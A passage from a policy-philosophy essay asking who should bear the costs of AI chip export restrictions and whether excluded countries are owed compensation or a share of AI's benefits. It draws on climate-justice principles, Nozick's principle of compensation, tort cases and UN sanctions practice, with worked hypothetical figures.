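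An excluded country can apply this principle to both the risk and the restriction. AI developers impose a risk on Brazilians without asking them, and a government that restricts chips to reduce that risk imposes a second burden on them, also without asking. The US government may have an excellent reason for the restriction, but it can hardly claim that Brazil owes anything because of the risk.

Simon Caney's main objection to charging contributors, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), is that part of the cost would go unpaid, because some emitters are dead, had a good excuse or are very poor. Charging contributors to AI risk would leave similar gaps. A start-up may publish a dangerous model and go bankrupt, and an anonymous hacker who uses stolen weights cannot be billed. Even the shares of solvent contributors are uncertain, because computing power is a poor measure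 of risk.

Caney concludes that contributors should pay for what they caused unless they are poor, and that other people must cover the rest. This is a sensible reply, because contributors who can pay should not be excused just because others cannot. The companies that train frontier models are among the richest in history.

### Ability to pay

Shue's second principle is that when everyone is bound to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most, regardless of fault. A flat charge of $1,000 could take one family's food money for a season and another family's money for a weekend away, so equal payments can require very unequal sacrifices.

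An obvious objection is that this makes innocent people pay. Norway trains no leading models, and its citizens may ask why their oil fund should pay for risks created in California. Caney answers that the duty comes from other people's need for protection, just as a strong swimmer should rescue a drowning child even if he did not push her into the lake. But he applies the principle mainly to costs that contributors have left unpaid, and he would first ask people whose wealth arose unjustly to pay. On this view, Norwegians could fairly ask that Nvidia's shareholders pay before they do.

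In climate policy, the contribution and ability-to-pay principles mostly assign costs to the same countries, because emissions and wealth have tended to go together. With AI, several rich countries have contributed little to the risk, and the Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of them. Switzerland, for example, would have faced a cap on its chips as a middle-tier country, and the ability-to-pay principle would have made it a large contributor to any fund for middle-tier countries. A rich country can be wronged and still owe help to others, as a rich person can, but this would be difficult to explain to Swiss voters.

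Shue's third principle holds that if some people have less than enough for a decent life and others have far more than enough, it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum. A scheme for reducing AI risk should therefore not take money from people below that minimum, whatever their government's share might otherwise be.

### Benefit

The beneficiary-pays principle would charge those who gain, even if they did not cause the problem and have little money. Caney raised a well-known difficulty for it in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005). Industrialisation changed who met whom and when they had children, so people alive today would not exist without it, and it therefore cannot have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. One reply is that countries and companies can be beneficiaries, and many of them existed before the emissions.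 The difficulty hardly arises for AI, because the main beneficiaries are firms and investors that predate the first frontier model.

The invented small country from the discussion of net burden shows what the principle could do. It gained $2.5 billion in lower risk from the effective restriction, the restricting state gained $150 billion, and the restriction cost the two of them $6.5 billion in all. If they split this cost in proportion to their gains, the small country would pay:

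$6.5bn × 2.5 ÷ 152.5 ≈ $107 million

The small country actually bore $1.5 billion, so the restricting state would owe it about $1.39 billion. With the less effective restriction, both gains shrink to a tenth and the shares stay the same. The small country would again pay $107 million, this time for a gain of $250 million, leaving it with a net gain of $143 million instead of a net loss of $1.25 billion.

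A small country may object to paying anything. A man who keeps a tiger cannot fairly charge his neighbours for its cage, because they were entitled to a street without a tiger. Similarly, when a restriction reduces the danger from the restricting state's own developers, other countries should not have to pay for that benefit. The US government can more reasonably ask other countries to share the cost of keeping chips from a third country's weapons programme, because that danger comes from elsewhere.

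Restrictions can also bring commercial gains. If a cap on local ownership forces Malaysian businesses to rent from American cloud companies, those companies receive a windfall. A government that takes 25% of the chip sales it permits also receives one. These gains are the easiest to charge for because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Dividing a $10 billion fund

Governments that accept more than one principle need a way to combine them. Baer, Athanasiou, Kartha and colleagues proposed one for the climate in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008). They calculate each country's share of the world's responsibility and its share of the world's capacity to pay, then take a weighted sum:

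share of the bill = w × responsibility share + (1 − w) × capacity share

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Capacity is people's income above a threshold of $7,500 a year each, adjusted for local prices, so the framework protects something like Shue's adequate minimum. A rich family in a poor country therefore adds to that country's capacity. Responsibility is emissions since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the threshold. For 2010, the framework assigned the United States about a third of the world's bill and India about half a percent.

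We can apply the formula to a hypothetical $10 billion fund that helps poorer countries with the costs of AI safety. Four countries pay into it. The leading AI country has 240 million people who earn $57,500 on average, and we assume for simplicity that none of them earns less than the threshold. Its capacity is therefore 240 million × $50,000 = $12 trillion. The same calculation gives $6 trillion for a rich country with few AI companies, $1.9 trillion for a middle-income country and $0.1 trillion for a poor one. Their shares of the total capacity are 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5%.

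Suppose we also know each country's true share of AI risk: 65% for the leader, 10% for the rich country, 25% for the middle-income country, which hosts one careless developer, and 0% for the poor country. Their shares of computing power are 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%. The table gives each country's payment in billions of dollars.

| Country | Capacity only (w = 0) | Half and half, true risk | Responsibility only, true risk | Half and half, compute | Responsibility only, compute |
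|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leader | 6.00 | 6.25 | 6.50 | 7.25 | 8.50 |
| Rich country | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle-income country | 0.95 | 1.725 | 2.50 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Poor country | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

The weights matter most to the rich country. Each shift of 0.1 from capacity to responsibility saves it $200 million, so it will argue that those who created the risk should pay. The leader has less reason to care as long as everyone uses true risk, because its payment stays between $6 billion and $6.5 billion.

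If computing power replaces true risk and the weights are equal, the leader pays $1 billion more and the middle-income country pays $1 billion less, because that country's careless developer owns few chips. This would reward the carelessness that a safety fund ought to discourage. A better formula might start from computing power and raise the share of any country whose developers fail inspections, though someone would have to carry out those inspections.

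The income threshold does most to protect the poor country. In this example, 90 million of its people earn $2,000 and 10 million earn $17,500. If we counted all income, its payment under the capacity-only rule would rise from $50 million to about $145 million.

Each country's share depends heavily on what counts as responsibility. If governments split the $10 billion by AI computing power received since 2022, the United States would pay $7.2 billion and China $1 billion. If they split it by carbon dioxide emitted since 1850, the United States would pay about $2 billion, China $1.3 billion and everyone else $6.7 billion. Copying climate law's division of costs into an AI treaty because it is familiar would therefore cut the United States' bill by about $5 billion. The whole fund would equal about 3.5% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, so a levy on developers could finance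 it without any contribution from Norwegians.

### Who wants the principle for AI

Two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, have explicitly asked for common but differentiated responsibilities in AI. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that they made the request in a joint statement during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They complain that poorer countries supply labour, minerals, energy and infrastructure to an industry that a few American and Chinese companies control, and receive too little in return. They also want public investment in computing resources that everyone can use.

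An excluded country would use the principle differently. The coalitions want a fairer share of what AI produces, and the concerns CADE reports do not include export controls or catastrophic risk. But a government objecting to a chip restriction could easily adapt the coalitions' demand, since both complaints begin with the concentration of AI in a few hands.

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, start from human rights law instead. They argue that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation under the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and they propose four tests of whether an arrangement is just: who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds capacity. A unilateral restriction would almost by definition do badly on the third test. One remedy they propose is phased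 access to computing power, which might suit a cautious exporter better than a demand for unlimited chips.

Governments have mostly asked for access without invoking the principle. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for an organisation of developing countries, reports that Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI's benefits must reach regions short of computing power, talent, data and money. At the same summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, and that September a White House official told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

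That is a rejection of global AI governance in general, and the US government does not seem to have made a detailed case against this principle. Its climate record suggests what that case would be. It refused in 1992 to treat contribution as a source of liability, and it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It would also object to grouping China with developing countries. China still negotiates on the climate as one, and no American government would accept an AI treaty that required less of Moonshot than of Anthropic on that ground. The objection is fair, but it applies only to a version of the principle with fixed lists of rich and poor countries. On the Court's reading, a country's duties change with its circumstances, and in AI, China is plainly a large contributor with the means to pay.

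In a separate proposal, *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) recommends an overhauled version of the principle for carbon dioxide emissions from AI data centres, along with better local data and consistent standards. Ray worries that developing countries will otherwise have to accept rules that a few powerful actors wrote without them. This is a much smaller legal step, because existing climate treaties already cover these emissions and we can measure them in tonnes, although Ray points out that operators disclose too little about their energy use.

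Responsibility for a model's emissions and for its capabilities can fall on different countries. If a Californian company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre that runs on coal power, the usual accounting rules count the emissions as Malaysia's, but most of the responsibility for what the model can do lies with the company.

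## Compensation for a restriction that is justified

The US government could be right to refuse chips to a Brazilian university and still owe the university compensation. We usually ask people to pay for what they did wrong, but there are clear cases in which someone acts rightly and still owes compensation.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a hiker trapped in the mountains by a sudden blizzard. The hiker finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Nobody would expect the hiker to freeze instead, but almost everyone thinks the hiker should afterwards pay for the food, the window and the furniture. Using a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Feinberg explains that the hiker infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because violating a right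 means infringing it wrongly.

Feinberg argues that property rights contain no unwritten exception for blizzards, because if they did, we could not explain the hiker's debt. If the hiker had infringed no right, the owner might deserve sympathy or charity, but nobody would owe him compensation.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar conclusion in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when the wind reached 50 miles per hour, and no tug would come out to move it. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that casting off would have been highly imprudent but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". If the ropes had snapped without anyone's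 negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

Chip restrictions are more like the replaced ropes than the drifting ship, because officials choose to keep them in place, know roughly who will lose, and have tightened them when buyers found ways round them. But the court treated cases in which the claimant's own property creates the danger differently, and the US government could argue that a foreign cluster is such property. This argument is convincing for a cluster that would serve a weapons programme, but much less so for one that would serve medical research.

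Feinberg discusses another of Thomson's examples, in which a villain drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front. You may destroy the tank to save your life. You would then owe the villain's heirs nothing but have a strong obligation to make amends to the child's parents. Many excluded buyers are in a milder version of the child's position, because they suffer from a measure aimed at someone else.

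Two of the Minnesota judges dissented. They thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. Their argument has some force against a data-centre owner in Johor who signed up Chinese tenants in 2025, when everyone in the industry knew that Washington might tighten its rules, but little against a hospital that merely ordered computers.

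### Nozick's principle of compensation

The hiker and the shipowner damaged things that already existed, whereas a chip restriction mostly stops people from doing something that might never have hurt anyone. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known account of what we owe people restricted in this way.

Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy. He might drive all his life without an accident, so banning him may not prevent any harm. But nobody can tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy are harmless, and Nozick asks why this man should "bear the full burden of our inability" to do so. In a society that depends on cars, the ban leaves him paying for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick concludes that the people who forbid him to drive in order to protect themselves must compensate him for the disadvantage.

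The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people stop another person from doing something because it might harm them.
2. The action might turn out to be harmless.
3. They gain security from the ban.
4. The ban disadvantages him compared with the normal situation.
5. Therefore, they must compensate him for that disadvantage.

Nozick argues that we could have a right to stop the driver on condition that we pay him. He is answering the objection that either we have a right to stop the driver, and owe him nothing for exercising it, or we have no such right and should leave him alone.

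Nozick had trouble saying which restricted activities qualify for compensation. He first tried limiting it to important activities that nearly everyone does, such as driving. This excludes someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, and he should plainly get nothing. But the result depends on how we describe the activity, since Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of "having fun", which everyone does. Nozick therefore considered the person's situation rather than the activity. A manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process gets nothing if he has other profitable ways of working, because most people cannot use the most profitable process imaginable either. If the process were his only possible living, perhaps he should be compensated.

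The principle therefore does not cover the whole loss. Nozick also denies that the driver may charge whatever the public would pay him to stay off the road. In an ordinary sale, the buyer gets something he would lack if the seller did not exist. People who pay a dangerous driver to stop get only the safety they would have had without him, so he has no claim to a share of their gain.

The public may also subtract what the driver saves. If a car would have cost him $4,000 a year and taxis cost $7,000, the public owes him $3,000. It can provide lifts instead of money if that is cheaper. Nozick discusses a parallel case, in which people may no longer enforce their own rights, and holds that those who can buy a substitute without being disadvantaged are owed nothing.

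Nozick gives a much better reason for refusing the driver a share of the public's gain than for refusing to compensate him for the rest of his loss. The ban leaves the manufacturer worse off, and it is not obvious why he should absorb this for his neighbours' benefit just because he remains as well off as most people. Nozick admitted that he was not entirely comfortable using a principle he had not fully worked out. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that every step of his justification of the state fails, including this principle. But we can accept that the epileptic driver deserves his taxi money without accepting Nozick's theory of the state.

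### From a driver to a country

Does the argument still work if the United States takes the place of the other motorists, and Brazil the place of the driver?

It makes little moral difference that the US rules formally forbid Nvidia to sell rather than the Brazilian university to buy. If a government let epileptics drive but forbade every dealer to sell them a car, it would owe them the same taxi fares. But a company that decides for itself not to sell does not forbid anyone to do anything, so under this principle Anthropic owed no compensation to the countries it left out of Project Glasswing.

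The premise about possible harm is more of a problem, because Nozick does not think we may forbid everything that might lead to harm. In his example, a country may not attack a neighbour that is arming itself merely because the neighbour might later decide to start a war, even if it could act against a machine that was equally likely to cause the same damage. Nozick suggests that we may not forbid an action that will cause harm only if someone later decides to do wrong. A cluster that could escape its operators' control by accident might be like the machine. A cluster that becomes dangerous only if its owner decides to build a weapon is more like the arming country, and on Nozick's view others may not restrict it, even with payment.

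That would rule out a large part of the official case for the chip controls. But US officials have a good answer, which is that Nozick's example concerns an attack on a country that is buying weapons, and almost nobody thinks that its neighbour must sell it the weapons. Even if we accept this answer for American sellers, the difficulty remains for foreign sellers that the foreign direct product rule restrains.

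The premise about security does not cover any part of a restriction that protects a commercial lead, and compensation does not make that part acceptable. Nozick's principle makes compensation a condition of the right to forbid dangerous activities. If the restricting state has no such right over a harmless competitor, it should lift that part of the restriction.

The premise about disadvantage depends on what is normal for a country. Few countries have a 50,000-chip cluster, so by this standard the cap in the AI Diffusion Rule would not have disadvantaged most of the middle tier. Using a good model in hospitals and banks is becoming normal, so losing access to all good models would be a disadvantage. What is normal also changes over time. Electricity was once a luxury for a few cities, but a country without it today is badly disadvantaged. A government that promises to compensate for disadvantage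 may therefore owe more each year as AI spreads, even if its restriction has not changed.

Compensating a country also differs from compensating a driver because the money often doesn't go to whoever bore the loss. If the US government pays the Brazilian government, the university may receive none of the money. Paying the university directly avoids this, though a government might object to foreigners choosing which of its institutions to fund.

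In other ways the comparison works better for states than for citizens, because Nozick begins with people who have no common government, and states still have none. It is weaker on enforcement, because a driver can take his claim to court, whereas a state that restricts chips normally decides for itself whether it owes anything.

### Article 27 and the limits of international law

International law has something close to the hiker's debt. A state that breaks an obligation may have an excuse, such as self-defence or necessity. Necessity means roughly that the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), relying on such an excuse is "without prejudice" to the question of compensation for any material loss, which means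 that the excuse does not by itself remove a duty to compensate.

Article 27 does not create a duty to pay compensation either. It leaves the question of payment open and gives no formula for answering it. It matters only if the state has broken an obligation. If no treaty or customary rule requires the United States to license chips for Brazil, the United States needs no excuse for refusing, and Article 27 does not apply. A country with a trade agreement that the restriction breaches would be in a better position. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, according to a published edition of the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001).

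### Jordan and Article 50

The United Nations Charter deals more directly with countries that suffer from measures aimed at others. When the Security Council imposes sanctions, Article 50 gives any other state with "special economic problems" as a result the right to consult the Council about a solution, but it does not mention payment. In 1967, Portugal said the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia entitled Mozambique, then its colony, to compensation, and asked the Council to arrange it. The Council took no specific action, according to the United Nations' *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council Resolutions* (1993).

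Article 50 had its largest test after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Twenty-one states asked for consultations over the sanctions on Iraq and put their losses at more than $30 billion. The Council's sanctions committee called Jordan's difficulties unique. Jordan had close economic ties to Iraq, had to replace Iraqi oil with oil at commercial prices, and received large numbers of refugees. The Secretary-General sent Jean Ripert, a former UN director-general, to assess the damage. Ripert reported Jordan's financial losses for 1990 and 1991 and called for aid, debt relief and new export markets. The Secretary-General then wrote to the foreign ministers of all states to ask for help.

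Many governments and agencies reported giving assistance, but in March 1991 all 21 states complained that the appeals "have not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs". The Council set up a Compensation Commission to deal with people's claims against Iraq for losses from the invasion itself, while countries that lost money by obeying lawful sanctions could ask for donations.

Appeals for help sometimes work. Zambia obeyed the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, its neighbour and main route to the sea. By November 1973, donors had fully covered that year's capital costs for Zambia's alternative transport links. But UN bodies later described the help as insufficient, and Zambia had to keep asking.

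Malaysia today is a little like Jordan in 1990, because it loses trade through measures aimed at a large partner. But it cannot use Article 50 of the UN Charter, since the Security Council did not impose the US chip controls. It is strange that third countries have a right to be heard when an international body has approved the sanctions, but not when one state imposes restrictions alone. The Secretary-General argued in the 1990s that protecting third states from such losses was fair and would encourage them to cooperate. The second reason is even stronger when a state acts alone. The US needs Malaysian customs officers to stop smugglers, and the Charter does not oblige Malaysia to help.

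### Objections to paying

Feinberg's remark that compensation presupposes a right does not clearly excuse the restricting state from paying. The driver with epilepsy has no right to anyone's car, but he claims that others should not stop a willing dealer from selling him one without compensating him. As the discussion of harm showed, an excluded buyer can plausibly claim the same protection when a seller is willing, even though nobody has a right to Nvidia's chips. A person who rejects any right to trade will not accept this argument, and should regard the payments as aid.

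US officials could also say that the restriction already compensates Brazilians by protecting them from catastrophe. This is a fair point about danger from third parties, but not about danger from American developers. Nozick observes that a protection racket gives its victims nothing of value, since they would be just as safe if the racketeers had never existed. Although US officials are not racketeers, they would make a similar mistake if they counted protection from American models as compensation to Brazil.

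Compensation could also strengthen the people whom the restriction is meant to weaken. It would make no sense to deny a hostile army $100 million of chips and then send it $100 million. Neither of the earlier arguments requires such a payment, because the tank driver's heirs get nothing and neither does the person who plays Russian roulette on his neighbours. Buyers whose intentions nobody can check are harder cases, but a government can compensate them with services that are difficult to misuse. For example, a hospital that receives monitored computing for reading X-rays cannot easily turn it into a weapon. This may free some of the hospital's own money for other purposes, but a few million dollars in a health budget is a tolerable risk.

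Losses are also hard to prove, and claimants have an incentive to exaggerate. The 21 states that claimed over $30 billion had estimated their losses themselves. UN officials assessed such figures by separating the effects of the sanctions from those of the wider crisis. Where a country could replace a lost import, they counted only the difference in price. For lost exports, they subtracted the cost of the materials that the exports would have used. They also preferred estimates covering six months to a year, which they could update, because over a longer period a country finds other uses for its resources.

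Much of this would carry over to chips. An assessor could use refused licences and signed contracts to estimate the extra cost of renting equivalent computing. This method would miss local firms that never applied because they expected a refusal, so payments would probably be too low. Payments could also attract fraud, since a company might order chips it didn't want in order to be refused. Compensating companies only with computing, for the purpose stated in their application, would remove most of the temptation. Some losses would be hard to attribute, as they were for UN officials, who disagreed about whether the sanctions or the crisis had caused the cost of bringing migrant workers home. An approximate payment is still usually fairer than none, and courts and insurers routinely settle uncertain claims.

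### Money, computing, guarantees and notice

Money is the most flexible form of compensation because the country can spend it on whatever it needs most. It is also the easiest to divert and the hardest to get through a legislature. American voters, for example, may accept a computing grant for a Brazilian hospital more readily than a cheque to the Brazilian treasury.

Subsidised computing is the closest equivalent to the taxi. If a university would have spent $10 million a year on its own cluster, and equivalent cloud computing costs $16 million, the restricting state could provide the service and charge the university $10 million. The university would get the same computing for the same price, but it would not have control, because the provider could see its activity and switch off the service. The arrangement could also subsidise American cloud companies, which would receive the $16 million.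 An open tender that included supervised providers in other countries would reduce this problem.

A guarantee of continued access addresses uncertainty about future access, which compensation in money or computing time does not remove. Such a guarantee is easy to give but also easy to break. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it reserved the right to reimpose them. A government that wanted foreigners to believe its guarantee could deposit money with a neutral bank, which would pay it out automatically if the government cut off access without the agreed notice. The government could still act in an emergency, but it would have to pay compensation.

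Advance notice reduces the need for compensation by preventing losses. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, whereas its replacement gave most of them only days. A hospital with four months' warning can change suppliers during its normal maintenance, but with no warning it may have to cancel appointments. Smugglers can also use four months' warning to stockpile chips, so long notice is better suited to services, which nobody can stockpile. Where security makes notice impossible, the restricting state should expect to pay more compensation, because its choice to act quickly causes customers greater losses.

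For most institutions that use AI, subsidised computing backed by a guarantee seems better compensation than cash. It would do little for a data-centre investor, who loses a business rather than access to a service.

### Who should pay

Nozick places the duty to compensate on those who impose a ban and benefit from it. In a related discussion of airport noise, he thinks it fairest for the airports and airlines, and ultimately their passengers, to pay. The businesses might soundproof the neighbours' houses and then pay for any remaining loss in value.

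The restricting state fits this description best, since it made the decision and gains from it. Making it pay would also give officials a reason to be careful. Nozick notes that if the public locked people up merely because they seemed likely to commit crimes, it would have to house them in something like a resort to compensate them properly. He expects the expense to discourage such schemes. Similarly, an official will probably block fewer orders if she has to find a substitute for each honest buyer than if blocking them costs her department nothing.

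Firms should contribute according to what they gain or the danger they add, so contributions should come from the cloud companies that win customers from a restriction and the developers whose models create the risk. Nvidia is a less suitable contributor because the restriction already reduces its sales. The government could also use its 25% payment from H200 sales to China, which would raise $2.5 billion for every $10 billion of sales. It would be fitting to spend some of that money on countries that lost access to the same technology.

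Whether allies should also pay is a harder question. Japan and the Netherlands coordinated some controls with the United States, so they share in the decision as well as the benefit. A country that is safer because of a restriction it never supported is only a beneficiary, and Britain, which the June 2026 order shut out, would not expect to be charged for it. The governments responsible could agree to let a claimant collect the whole amount from any one of them, which would then recover the others' shares. This would stop them from sending the claimant back and forth. In practice, the restricting state would probably have to pay first.

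### Three ways to calculate the bill

The small country in the net-burden example loses an invented $1.5 billion because of a restriction. Investors lose $900 million of that in profits from data centres, but they have other good uses for their money. Hospitals, universities and public agencies would have spent $500 million on their own chips. They instead rent computing for $900 million, which costs them $400 million more. The remaining $200 million is the cost of weaker cyber defence.

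Compensation for the full loss would be $1.5 billion. Under Nozick's principle, the investors get nothing, because losing their best option does not disadvantage them compared with other people. That leaves $600 million. If $100 million of this falls on private hospitals that can easily afford it, the payment is $500 million.

The net loss is what remains after subtracting the value of the country's extra safety, which was $2.5 billion for the effective restriction and $250 million for the less effective one. If half of that safety only protects the country from the restricting state's own developers, we should arguably subtract only the other half.

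| Basis of payment ($ billion) | Effective restriction | Less effective restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Disadvantage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net loss, subtracting all of the safety gain | 0 | 1.25 |
| Net loss, subtracting half of the safety gain | 0.25 | 1.375 |

The restricting state could afford any of these payments to one small country, since it gains $145 billion from the effective restriction and $10 billion from the other after its own costs. If 150 countries were in the same position, full compensation would cost $225 billion, which is more than the restricting state gains, so it would do better to abandon even the effective restriction. Everyone would then be worse off, because each of the 150 countries gains $1 billion from that restriction without any payment. Compensation for disadvantage would cost $75 billion, so the restriction would go ahead.

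The less effective restriction should not go ahead, because it costs the countries $230 billion in total and gives them safety worth only $52.5 billion. A restricting state that pays nobody will impose it anyway to get its $10 billion. Having to make any of the payments in the table would stop the state, because even the smallest is $75 billion. Nozick expected this effect and thought it right for people to drop a ban if their extra security is worth too little to cover the compensation.

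Paying the net loss gives the right answer in both cases as long as everyone knows the probabilities. But the restricting state would supply most of the estimates, and it could reduce its bill to zero by claiming that the probability of catastrophe fell by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.005, which would be hard to disprove. An assessor can work out most of the disadvantage from rental prices and hospital accounts, without estimating the risk. That is a good reason to use disadvantage as the ordinary basis for payment, even though doing so pays the small country $500 million for a restriction that already benefits it and pays honest data-centre investors nothing.

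## Benefit-sharing as a condition of legitimacy

A country that never planned to buy advanced chips may have lost very little from a restriction, so nobody owes it much compensation. It can still ask why it should respect a rule that foreigners wrote and that mostly benefits those foreigners. One answer is that a state may exclude others from AI only if it also gives them a share of AI's benefits.

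If the US government pays for a computing centre in Recife, the purpose of the payment determines when the United States may stop paying. The payment is compensation if it makes up for chips that Brazilian universities did not get. It is aid if Americans pay because Brazilian hospitals need the help, and Congress may then end it at any time. It is a purchase if Brazil promises in return to search cargo for smuggled chips, and the payment stops if the searches stop. It is benefit-sharing if Brazilians receive the centre as their share of the gains from AI, whether or not they lost anything or do anything in return. One centre could serve several of these purposes.

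*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any effort to speed up international access to AI's benefits. The motives it lists range from promoting economic growth in poor countries to winning allies and markets for the United States or China. Much of what it describes would count as aid or purchase in the Recife example.

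### What gives a rule-maker standing

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people subject to the rules must have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on whether they approve of a particular rule. A chess club member who agreed to the club's rules, for example, has a reason to follow even one she thinks is silly. Legitimacy in this sense is separate from whether people believe an institution is legitimate.

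A rule can be right even if its maker has no right to impose it. If a stranger smells gas and tells you not to light a match, you should obey, but only because of the gas, and he gains no right to tell you what to do tomorrow. Similarly, Malaysians may have an excellent reason to help keep chips from a weapons programme but no reason to accept the next rule the US government writes. This matters to US officials, who need foreign customs officers to keep helping them. Buchanan and Keohane think support may last longer if it rests on moral reasons and not just on fear or self-interest.

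Buchanan and Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" proposes three tests of legitimacy. An institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals. An institution that fails one test may still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more tests it passes. Outsiders must also be able to check its performance, so officials should justify their more consequential policies in public and let critics respond.

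The AI Diffusion Rule did better on this last point than the June 2026 order, because the Bureau of Industry and Security published its reasons and took comments, whereas the order gave no specific details. The sale of H200 chips to China is hard to reconcile with the stated goals of the chip controls. Buchanan and Keohane cite a finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Excluded countries could similarly object that the H200 became acceptable once the US government was to receive 25% of the price.

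Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that states create by agreement, such as the World Trade Organization, not about one government's export office. But it would be odd to hold a state to a lower standard because it acts alone. They think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting inside such bodies than outside them.

### The argument for sharing

The argument is:

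1. A state may make rules for outsiders only if no feasible alternative would leave them better off.
2. Exclusion from AI without a share of the gains leaves outsiders worse off than a feasible alternative, namely the same exclusion with a share.
3. Therefore, a state may exclude outsiders from AI only if it gives them a share.

Nobody could satisfy the requirement about alternatives if it were taken literally, because the United States could always give Brazil a dollar more. Buchanan and Keohane's test is more moderate. They doubt an institution's legitimacy if people could, without excessive cost, replace it with one that provides significantly greater benefits. They also count benefits overall, not separately for each outsider. The argument for sharing needs a requirement somewhere in between, such as not leaving outsiders much worse off than they would be under a rule that serves the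 same purpose at modest extra cost. Such a requirement is plausible because a gain to Americans does not by itself give Brazilians a reason to respect a rule.

Even the moderate version may set too high a standard for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane warn against confusing legitimacy with justice, since people who refuse to support any imperfect institution will make the world less just. A trade body might divide its gains unfairly and still have the right to set rules. They also object to "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources to fulfil it. But the US government's duty would rest on having made the rule that keeps other people from buying chips, not merely on having plenty of them. Refusing to share anything, when sharing would be safe and cost little, is also a much worse fault than dividing the gains unevenly.

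Whether benefit-sharing is feasible depends on how effective the restriction is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the effective restriction gains the small country $1 billion and the restricting state $145 billion. Suppose the state spends $500 million to give the small country monitored access to its models, and the access is worth $400 million to that country. The country's gain rises to $1.4 billion. The state could make the same offer to 150 such countries for $75 billion and still be $70 billion ahead. With the less effective restriction, the same access only reduces the small country's loss from $1.25 billion to $850 million. The state gains just $10 billion from that restriction, and offering access to 20 countries would use all of it, so the state should drop the restriction instead.

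US officials could object that a rule which prevents a catastrophe has already benefited everyone. That would be true of an effective restriction, but the argument for benefit-sharing depends on comparing the restriction with better versions of it, as well as with no restriction. Suppose a council builds a flood wall to protect a valley, and the wall cuts a farmer's field in two. The council could have added a gate for very little money but didn't bother. The farmer has good reason to leave the wall standing, since it protects him too, but also to doubt that the council should be making such decisions for him.

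The objection is stronger in an emergency, when a restriction should not be delayed to work out how to share the benefits. Buchanan and Keohane similarly accept that an institution may fail one of their tests and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is willing to correct the fault. A government could therefore impose a short restriction without sharing the benefits while it investigates a newly discovered danger, though it would have a weaker excuse after two or three years.

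The other main objection is that benefits cannot replace a say in making the rules. A man whose brother manages his money well and pays him a generous allowance can still complain that he should be the one managing it. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) holds that when states make international law, the distribution of authority to make the rules matters more than how much effort each party devotes to them. Buchanan and Keohane would presume a global institution illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. They allow exceptions, for example when a democracy objects to a body that is trying to stop it from waging an unjust war, but a Brazilian university's order for medical research is not comparable to an unjust war.

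This objection shows that a share of the benefits is not enough. A share may still be necessary, because a country with a vote could be repeatedly outvoted and receive nothing. The argument therefore supports benefit-sharing as one condition of legitimacy among several, and only for restrictions that last.

### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

Governments have tied restrictions on dangerous technology to promises of benefits before. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties, including the five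 recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

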